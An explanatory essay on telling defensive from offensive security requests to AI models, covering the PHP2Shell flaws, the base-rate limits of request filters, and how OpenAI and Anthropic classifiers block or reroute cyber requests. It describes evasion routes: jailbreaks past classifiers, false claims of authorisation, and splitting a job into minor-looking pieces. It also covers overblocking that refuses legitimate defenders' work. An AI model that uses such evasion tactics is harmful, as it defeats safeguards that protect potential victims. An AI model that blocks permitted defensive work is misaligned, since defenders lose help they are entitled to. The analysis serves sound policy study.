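# Can defensive and offensive use of AI be told apart from individual security requests?

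## What do fixing a software flaw and attacking through it have in common?

Defenders look for flaws in software to repair them, while attackers look for the same flaws to steal data, spy or extort money. Much of their work is the same, and they use the same tools for it. AI models can now do a good deal of that work for anyone who asks, so the companies that run the models have to decide which requests to answer, often with little to go on except the request itself. For example, a request to find the weak point in a login page may come from the site's owner doing routine maintenance or from a stranger preparing to break in.

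A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do this, and a *proof of concept* is a minimal exploit made to show that a vulnerability is real. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as no patch for it exists, usually because the software's maker does not know about it.

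Tools and knowledge are *dual use* when they serve both legitimate and harmful ends unchanged. Exploits are a clear example, since the same code does the same thing whoever runs it. A test differs from an intrusion in having *authorisation*, which is permission from a system's owner or operator to test it within a stated scope. Companies hire specialists to attack them on those terms, which is called penetration testing or red teaming. Many also run *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them under published rules.

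### The shared steps

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes one such case. The company had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix. An attacker would have taken the same steps up to the report to Google.

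| Step | What a defender needs it for | Does an attacker do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | To learn how the program treats what strangers send it | Yes |
| Find a flaw | To know what needs repair | Yes |
| Reproduce it | To make sure the flaw is real | Yes |
| Judge its severity | To decide what to repair first | Yes, to decide what is worth using |
| Write a fix | To remove the flaw | No, but attackers read the fix |
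| Test the fix | To make sure the flaw is gone | Partly, in search of an incomplete fix |
| Disclose | To let the maker, and then the users, protect themselves | No, silence suits an attacker better |

Fixing a flaw and attacking through it overlap most in the early steps, which take most of the skill and labour. After the first four steps, an attacker chooses victims, breaks into their systems and maintains access. A penetration tester may do much of that too, with permission.

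### Why a defender needs a working attack

Reproducing a flaw and judging its severity are the hardest tasks for anyone who wants to help only defenders, because both require something that works as an attack. A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, and a proof of concept lets a program's maintainers, who have limited time, find out quickly.

Working out how a flaw could be exploited also tells defenders how serious it is. A flaw that gives an intruder control of a machine needs fixing before one that only crashes a program. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), Noa Hen, co-founder of the security firm Alt Security, frames the issue as questions about the intruder: "Can they leak my data? Can they take over user accounts?" A defender can answer them only by working out what an attacker could do. The need grows with the number of findings,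 because defenders have to decide which to fix first. OpenAI, for example, counted more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system that could give an intruder higher privileges.

The direct way to check a patch is to run the proof of concept against the old version, where it should work, and against the new one, where it should fail. Without a working proof of concept, a team has to trust its reading of the code. One of OpenAI's tests of its own models awards points for finding severe flaws, building a working proof of concept and writing a good report, so a model that declined to build the proof of concept would score badly as a defender's assistant.

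### What models can do now

Until recently, few people could carry out the shared steps, which gave everyone a little protection. That protection has weakened. The clearest public evidence is OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement of 1 September about GPT-6 Astra. This was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. A model earns that rating if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-protected real-world systems. It also earns the rating if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end.

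Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities in V8. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them as part of an attack, and OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers. In separate trials directed by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

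OpenAI obtained its Astra test results with the wider access it gives vetted security users. The default version is more restricted. The company has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

ExploitBench measures the ability to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which defenders use to rank bug reports and attackers use just after a patch comes out.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 these steps happened in public and in the wrong order. Security researchers used AI models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites. They found two critical flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell. Combined, the flaws could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

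According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), the flaws had survived for years, and researchers used AI to turn them into working attacks while defenders used it to test the fixes. Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said that frontier models had substantially lowered the barrier to turning the decade-old bug into a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). Wiz was describing what a defender had achieved, but the barrier is just as low for anyone else.

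Researchers who find such a flaw normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and withhold the details until a patch is ready, so that defenders get a head start. This time word leaked early. The security firm OffSeq runs decoy servers, which exist only to record what attackers send them. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first suspicious request reached these servers on the evening of 20 October, about sixteen hours before the PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October. Many website operators, including government agencies, took their sites offline as a precaution.

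Even without a leak, a patch shows both defenders and attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. The hosting company Falcon Internet, writing about an earlier round of PHP fixes, called a published patch "effectively a map to the vulnerability". It argued that most exploitation happens between the day a fix comes out and the day an operator installs it. A hosting company has some interest in saying so, but government evidence suggests the same. A joint advisory of 8 October, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), lists eight vulnerabilities that the hackers were exploiting. They date from 2014 to 2023, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers for a decade after it becomes public.

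Keeping flaws secret until everyone has fixed them doesn't solve the problem either. Alt Security told Matthews in November that makers had fixed the five flaws it had named publicly in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many of the dozens it had reported privately had not yet been fixed.

By 26 October, decoys and sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks on PHP servers from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had also recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys. He had set these decoys up to favour the attacker, so the break-ins proved that the flaws were exploitable, but not that an attack would work everywhere. Nobody had yet publicly confirmed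 a successful attack on a real organisation.

On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, the devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network. The intruder had broken into most of them on 23 and 24 October. Two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. On 30 October, Jones (2026) named the manufacturer and described the campaign as AI-enabled in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*.

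Two dozen compromised firewalls is a small number. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, put the number of exposed installations that the flaws might affect at more than 22.6 million, and reported no compromised site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. It may have, but the number of compromised systems was probably low partly because of the fast patching, the shutdowns and the work needed to adapt the exploit to each kind of system.

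### Could the quality of an exploit give its maker away?

That work suggests a place to draw a line. The argument would be that a model could help demonstrate a flaw, which defenders need, and refuse to help build a dependable weapon, which only attackers need.

PHP2Shell does not support this. A security company, Trail of Bits, built one of the most dependable exploits described in those weeks and did not release it. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, had called it "production-grade" and said it worked against servers with ordinary settings under normal load. There were good defensive reasons to build such an exploit. Operators deciding whether to shut down a public service needed to know whether an ordinary server was in danger, and Karimi's decoys could not show that.

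Trail of Bits was one of many firms doing this. Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at the security firm watchTowr, described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Tokens are the units by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. If Knott is even roughly right, those companies received a great many requests that week to make the same exploit work, most of them from defenders. Some may well have come from intruders. Greig reported that Dream found signs that the attacker behind the firewall campaign had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

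### Where the paths part

The firewall campaign shows where an attacker's work differs from a defender's. The intruder started from about 19,000 internet-reachable firewalls and narrowed them by country and software version to 240 targets. The intruder broke into 24, left only a way to return later on 22 of them, and concentrated on the two with the government connection. Repairing PHP requires none of these steps. The two cases differ in whose machines the exploit ran against, whether the owners had agreed, whom the finder told and what happened after the break-in. These facts are all external to the code. A firewall's maker could also ask for an exploit to be adapted to one model, and the finished code would look the same as an attacker's.

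Of these, permission matters most, since it can turn even a real break-in into a legitimate test. Laws on computer intrusion also rely on it. Permission is often a plain fact that someone can look up, as when a signed contract names the systems and the dates. Bug bounties are less clear, because they invite strangers in under general rules that the two sides can read differently.

Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral disagreed over this in October 2026. Cathedral, which former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours and had reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. The 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*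 notes that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days failing to get in through Anthropic's own software, and had then turned to business software that it bought from other companies.

Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for flaws, and Cathedral says that it worked within Anthropic's disclosure programme and reported its findings to Anthropic and to the software's makers. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Cathedral's reply that it had kept its access to data to the bare minimum, in line with good research practice. It also reports that Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed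 Cathedral's draft at the request of the *Washington Post* and judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. So the intrusion may have been useful to defenders and still have broken the rules. The purchased software complicates the question of permission, because Anthropic can open its own systems to testers but cannot by itself give permission on behalf of the companies that make the products it uses.

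Anthropic was in a good position to judge. It had set the terms of the programme, and its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access the same day, but still ended up in a public argument with Cathedral about what the invitation had covered. A company whose model is asked to help with such a test usually has only the user's word that an invitation exists.

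## Can the wording of one request show what it is for?

Besides the user's stated purpose, the company has the text of the request. How much it can infer about the purpose from that text depends on how often attackers send the text compared with how often defenders do.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the wording of a request should change the odds that it is malicious. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from attackers. Before anyone reads a request, the odds that it is malicious are *p* to (1 − *p*). Reading it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of attackers' requests that consist of this text divided by the fraction of defenders' requests that do. If the text is ten times as common among attackers' requests, the odds rise tenfold. If it is equally common in both groups, the ratio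 is 1 and the odds don't change, so the company has learned nothing about why the user wants the task done.

The same limit applies to blocking rules. If attackers and defenders send the same mix of texts, any rule that reads only the text, however sophisticated, blocks the same share of both groups. A strict rule might block 80% of each, and a lenient one 5%. Real mixes overlap only in part. If 70% of the two mixes coincide, such a rule can block a share of attackers at most 30 percentage points higher than the share of defenders it blocks.

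In security work, the overlap between the wording of defensive and offensive requests is probably large. When OpenAI launched a vetted-access scheme in February 2026, it gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students had to ask how intruders' techniques work, and they used the words an intruder would use.

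Attackers' requests can also look routine. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that attackers often use AI assistants for basic help, such as technical questions and debugging. Safety tests have instead used prompts such as a request for instructions on making money with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A filter that does well on such a test can catch people who state a criminal purpose, but an attacker who expects a filter will leave that purpose out.

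### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are also rare, so even when their wording differs, most of the requests a filter flags can be legitimate. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 security requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
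| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, about 1.9%, are correct. The filter is still somewhat useful, since a flagged request is about 19 times as likely to be malicious as the average one. But for half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests while still catching 95% of the malicious ones.

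Security specialists have long known this problem from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on a network. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a hypothetical small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before the share of right ones fell to 2%. An AI company's filter can block requests without waiting for a person to respond, so its mistakes affect users instead of staff.

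*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found the problem still unsolved, and newer detectors have it too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that check whether an outsider has taken over an AI agent. Given an attack and a harmless run, one of them ranked the attack as more suspicious about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the invented example, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", the harmless cases that most resemble attacks, which in security work are defenders' requests.

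All of this depends on *p*, for which there is little public evidence. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) sorted 450 real prompts by theme and classed 6.9% as harmful or offensive. At that rate, the hypothetical filter would be right 58% of the time. However, the study classed prompts by what they asked for, so an attacker who asked a plain technical question would count as an ordinary user, and some people who wrote the harmful or offensive prompts may have been curious or joking.

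### When does blocking pay?

Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) observes. Whether 4,995 wrong flags are too many depends on what is at stake. Let *H* be the harm that a malicious user could do with the answer, and *B* the benefit that a legitimate user would get from it. Blocking prevents an average harm of *pH* and gives up an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. It therefore pays when

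*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

At *p* = 0.001, the harm *H* has to be more than 999 times the benefit *B*. Both should count only the difference the answer makes. If an attacker could get the same help from a free tool, *H* is small, and if a defender could, *B* is small too.

A flag changes the calculation because it changes *p*. In the invented example, blocking flagged requests is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 53 times the benefit. For requests that passed the filter, the harm would have to be more than about 19,000 times the benefit. The filter is therefore useful whenever the true ratio of harm to benefit is between those two numbers, even though 98% of its flags are wrong. Below 53 the company should answer every request, and above 19,000 it should block every request.

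Suppose the company vets some of its customers, and only 1 in 100,000 requests from this group is malicious. The threshold for a flagged request then rises from 53 to about 5,260. If misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm as legitimate use does good, the company should refuse a flagged request from the general public but answer an identically worded one from a vetted customer. This difference in treatment is justified only if the vetting has actually lowered *p*.

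Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a similar rule in words. Claude is meant to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. It should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It may carry out other tasks even if most people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the rest is high. On the simple formula, refusing a task that one user in a million could misuse implies that the harm is about a million times the benefit.

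Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an actual choice of threshold for security requests. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Claude model, in June with extra classifiers, which are automated systems that sort requests and can trigger a block. It set them to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. That makes sense if the company thinks *H* is very large compared with *B*. Anthropic also made wrong blocks less harmful by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of leaving them unanswered.

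### What a stated purpose is worth

The wording of a request often includes a reason for it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude usually can't verify these reasons, but that they can still make a malicious reading more or less likely. It also says that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, which may be a fair way to assign blame but does little to help the victim.

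The wording of a request can be strong evidence of malice but only weak evidence of a legitimate purpose. Anyone can claim to have permission to test a system, and once attackers learn that the claim helps, they will include it as often as defenders do. Its likelihood ratio will then be one, meaning that it no longer helps distinguish them. An admission of malice is stronger evidence because hardly any defender would write one. In the constitution's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want the knife to kill their sister.

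Current models differ in how they respond to a user's stated purpose. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) put different preambles in front of the same security tasks. In one preamble, the user claimed to be doing a university assignment, which any user could say. With that preamble, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of the risky requests, down from 54.5% without it. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but helped with fewer of the safe ones. Other models hardly changed.

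### Judging the content instead

One response is to ignore the stated purpose and judge the request by what the answer would accomplish. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public version of this idea. The UK government's AI Security Institute partly funded the work, which was done at Irregular, an AI security company.

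Linder and colleagues start with two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably contain passwords, copy them elsewhere, and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their preambles. Three frontier models refused the one with a malicious preamble and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues call this inconsistent because the malicious preamble changes the stated intent but not the technical substance. Refusing a user who admits to malice is still reasonable. Carrying out the other request is harder to defend, because the experts who rated it saw little defensive benefit and thought legitimate users would seldom ask for it.

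Security specialists built the framework by writing requests that ranged from harmless to plainly malicious and rating them without considering any stated intent. They then looked for requests with identical ratings that a sensible policy might still treat differently. Each such case showed that the ratings had missed something, so they revised the scheme and searched again. When they found no more obvious cases, the scheme had five dimensions.

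| Dimension | What the experts rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would perform | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user means ill | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer displays | Novice to expert with ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible to essential |
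| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

Requests about one private codebase show how the first dimension works. Asking the model to check the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, asking for common security flaws contributes a little, and asking for exploits for those flaws contributes a meaningful part. If the user also wants the model to find exposed systems on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model would be performing almost the whole attack. That last request shows its purpose because it involves strangers' machines. The request for exploits doesn't show its purpose, because a similar request could have come from one of the security firms that built exploits for the two PHP flaws in October 2026 or from the intruder who used those flaws to break into firewalls.

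The other dimensions can separate requests that look almost alike. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class. The experts rated the Windows question as common among legitimate users and low in risk, and the network question as uncommon, riskier and far more demanding.

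A company needs a policy to turn the ratings into decisions, and the paper gives three samples without recommending one. Of nine combinations of ratings, the most permissive policy allows answers for eight, the middle one for five and the strictest for one. In the terms of the decision rule, the framework is a careful way to estimate *H* and *B*, and the policy sets the threshold between them.

The framework helps much less with *p*. Its fifth dimension measures only how often legitimate users make a request, and a rare request is weak evidence of malice because many honest administrative jobs are also rare. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could also rate how often illegitimate users make each request, and that the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more than either alone. This would bring the framework close to the likelihood ratio, but it would require data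 on attackers that a panel of specialists does not have.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They call the frequency ratings "highly subjective", because specialists base them on the places they have worked, and recommend real traffic data instead. Specialists also disagreed about how much expertise one well-known technique for extracting data requires. The team rated its examples by hand and did not settle how software could rate millions of requests. The framework also applies to each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into pieces that each rate as minor.

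### How large is the middle?

A critic could fairly reply that many requests are not ambiguous, as Anthropic argued in July 2026 when it explained what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Some tasks, such as building ransomware or software that destroys data, help attackers far more than defenders. The wording of such a request raises *p* and shows that *H* is large compared with *B*, so a company can refuse without knowing anything else about the user. Help with installing patches or reading logs is safe to give even to a criminal, so a company can agree to these requests based on their wording, even though the wording doesn't reveal their purpose.

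Offensive and defensive use overlap somewhat even at the extremes. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection. Exploit development, penetration testing and much of security professionals' other daily work fall between the extremes. For these tasks, Anthropic writes, the difference between offensive and defensive use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

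There is some evidence that people reveal their intent more often than this suggests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and only the apparent intent changes. The language model that wrote the ambiguous versions often made them too innocent or too malicious, and the researchers had to correct or discard those. Neutral wording seems to take some care, but an attacker has good reason to take that care and can try again after a refusal.

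Ambiguous requests seem to be rare among ordinary users. Of the 450 prompts in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, about seven asked for help with assessing or fixing vulnerabilities, and a third were general knowledge questions. A filter could block most ambiguous requests and few members of the public would notice, but professional defenders would, because such tasks make up so much of their work.

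*CyberDualEval* examines one such task, writing a proof of concept. Three security specialists rated how far a minimal proof of concept for each of 430 known vulnerabilities would take someone towards an unauthorised attack. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated 157 at 1 or 2 and 273 at 3 or 4, including 193 at 4. A rating of 4 means the proof of concept is already an attack or needs only trivial changes to become one. A defender can't ask for something weaker in these cases, because it wouldn't confirm the flaw. The ratings probably overstate how common the problem is, since about 80% of the vulnerabilities came from two public collections that lean towards flaws with working exploits.

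The ratings measure something real. When Saebo and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a working proof of concept from the top level, it built a full exploit in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 without that help. But two specialists gave the same request the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was lower or higher risk 82.4% of the time. They were rating only how dangerous the code would be, which is easier to judge from a request than what the user means to do with it.

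## How do AI companies write the line into rules and filters?

An AI company can write rules about a request's purpose, which is what it cares about, or about the type of activity, which it can recognise in the request. OpenAI's written policy mostly covers purpose and permission, while Anthropic's published categories mostly cover activities. The two companies' filters on live traffic differ less than their written rules.

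### The written rules

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use activity when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Intent and authorisation distinguish a penetration test from a break-in, but they lie outside the request, so a program that reads only the request can't apply the policy.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. Its examples are ordinary tasks such as translating a text, modifying code and creating a website.

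A rule about purpose still lets the company act against an account later, once other evidence of intent turns up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says the company may penalise dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm.

Google's public rules are shorter. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids content that facilitates malware, phishing or the disruption of other people's services. It allows exceptions, for example for educational or scientific reasons, so whether prohibited content qualifies for an exception depends partly on the user's purpose.

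Anthropic published a much more detailed list in July 2026, when it set out what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, exploit development, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block for the time being |
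| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing cryptographic protocols for research, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying malware, security training | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic prohibits an activity if it is overtly criminal, could do very serious harm, or helps attackers far more than defenders. In effect, the company weighs harm against benefit once for a whole class of requests rather than separately for each user.

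The high-risk category groups penetration tests and bug bounties with hacking in general, even though such tests and bounties involve permission by definition. The classifiers are therefore meant to block even a tester who holds a signed contract. Anthropic agrees that this work is legitimate, and expects to block it only "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". For now, it restricts the activity because it can't yet check well enough who is asking.

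A few entries on the list do depend on facts outside the request, such as removing "stolen data" from its owner's devices and gaining access by "unauthorized means". Someone who asks for help copying files to another machine rarely says who owns them. The classifier has to infer ownership from the surrounding text or treat the request based on what such copying is usually for.

For Fable 5, Anthropic wanted to block "high-uplift" vulnerability searches, meaning those that turn up flaws other widely available models could not easily find. This test is based on how much the answer adds to what the user could get elsewhere, not on the user's purpose or the type of activity. That is the right way to measure harm, but it is hard to apply in advance, because a request to check a file for flaws looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or something only a top specialist would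 notice.

The boundary also moves as other tools improve. In its proposed scale for rating *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when the flaw became public, this would have helped an attacker greatly. Today every scanner detects it, so the same help would add nothing.

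### From a request to a block

The first layer of enforcement is the model's own training. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse tasks that the company's safety policy disallows. Some of this training takes place in simulated working environments built from real security-related traffic. OpenAI intends the model to avoid harmful actions during a long task as well as harmful answers in a chat.

Users can influence these refusals with false claims. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. This is one reason to have checks outside the model.

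The next check is a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in a model's activations, such as the pattern that tends to accompany a security topic. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds little computation and can run on all traffic. Fable 5.1's probe escalates every conversation it flags as related to cybersecurity.

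A classifier, which is a separate language model, then examines the escalated conversations. The system uses the results from both the probe and the classifier to determine whether to block a conversation. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible. SC Media described the same two stages when Fable 5 came out in June.

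OpenAI's system has a similar structure. A fast classifier flags conversations that concern cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. A specially trained reasoning model then classifies the answer within a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether the answer is harmful.

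In both systems, the first screen mostly sorts by topic, which reduces wrong blocks for the general public but does little for defenders. Suppose the probe wrongly escalates 1 in 100 questions about cooking, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 20 of the harmless conversations that reach it. The system then blocks only 1 in 2,000 questions about cooking. But a defender's questions are about security, so the probe correctly escalates nearly all of them, and the system blocks about 1 in 20. Any ability to tell a defender from an attacker must therefore come almost entirely from the classifier.

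The companies also respond differently when a filter blocks a request. OpenAI's monitor stops the answer. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did. The Hacker News (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch that users are told about the switch. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently throughout its tests of offensive ability, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with security tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

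A defender whose legitimate request triggers the fallback loses only the newer model's extra capability. That loss can be large for difficult work, where a defender would most want the newer model.

### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

Fable 5 came out alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, because it considered the model better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled specialists. To let everyone else use the model for other work, Anthropic accepted that a larger margin would wrongly block more requests. Writers and accountants get a stronger model and lose almost nothing. The wrong blocks mostly affect defenders, and some have complained.

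The margin also makes the filter's failures less serious. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic thought all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor in this way. But Anthropic then trained another classifier while a US government order kept the model offline, and the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

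Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This is a share of all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security. It therefore doesn't measure the false-positive rate for defenders, which would be the share of legitimate security requests that the system blocked.

The fallback rate across all sessions can be very different from the rate in legitimate security sessions. Suppose that 4% of sessions involve a fallback and 5% involve legitimate security work. The filter could have interrupted as many as 80% of the security sessions, if all the fallbacks happened there, or none of them, if all the fallbacks happened elsewhere.

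The fallbacks also include correct blocks, and some have nothing to do with hacking. For instance, Fable 5 has a classifier against distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). A session can contain one request or several hundred, so even a figure for security sessions alone would not give a rate per request.

### What counts as a mistake?

A proper false-positive rate would still depend on which blocks the company counts as mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking an authorised penetration tester is not a false positive, because the classifier is meant to block penetration testing for the general public. OpenAI's written policy is based on intent and authorisation, so the tester would not have broken it. A company that classifies by activity could therefore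 lower its false-positive rate by moving an activity into a forbidden category, without helping any more defenders.

The same choice affects how success is measured. Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the maximum score on Anthropic's test of how many harmful exchanges they catch, but the test counts high-risk dual use as harmful, along with prohibited use. The score therefore shows that the classifiers reliably recognise exploit development and penetration testing, and catching a defender's request for either would count as much as catching an attacker's.

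Anthropic measured the effect on defenders using a sample of security-related traffic from two earlier models. A language model identified the sessions it classified as purely defensive, and Anthropic then checked how many of them each filter would have blocked. Fable 5.1's filter would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. This is useful evidence from real use, instead of invented prompts, that the filter has improved. But the language model had only the session records, so it would have classified an intruder's session as defensive if the intruder had asked only for defensive-looking work, and it could not have confirmed that a tester had permission.

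### How the line has moved

When Fable 5 launched, The Hacker News described its security classifier as broad. It covered exploit development and offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others). The categories Anthropic published in July treated searching for ordinary vulnerabilities as low-risk, but much of that work still fell within the safety margin.

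Anthropic moved the line in September with Fable 5.1, which, like Opus 5, lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship their products. Anthropic reasons that people who search source code are more often defenders, while people who search binaries more often lack access to the source, as an attacker typically would.

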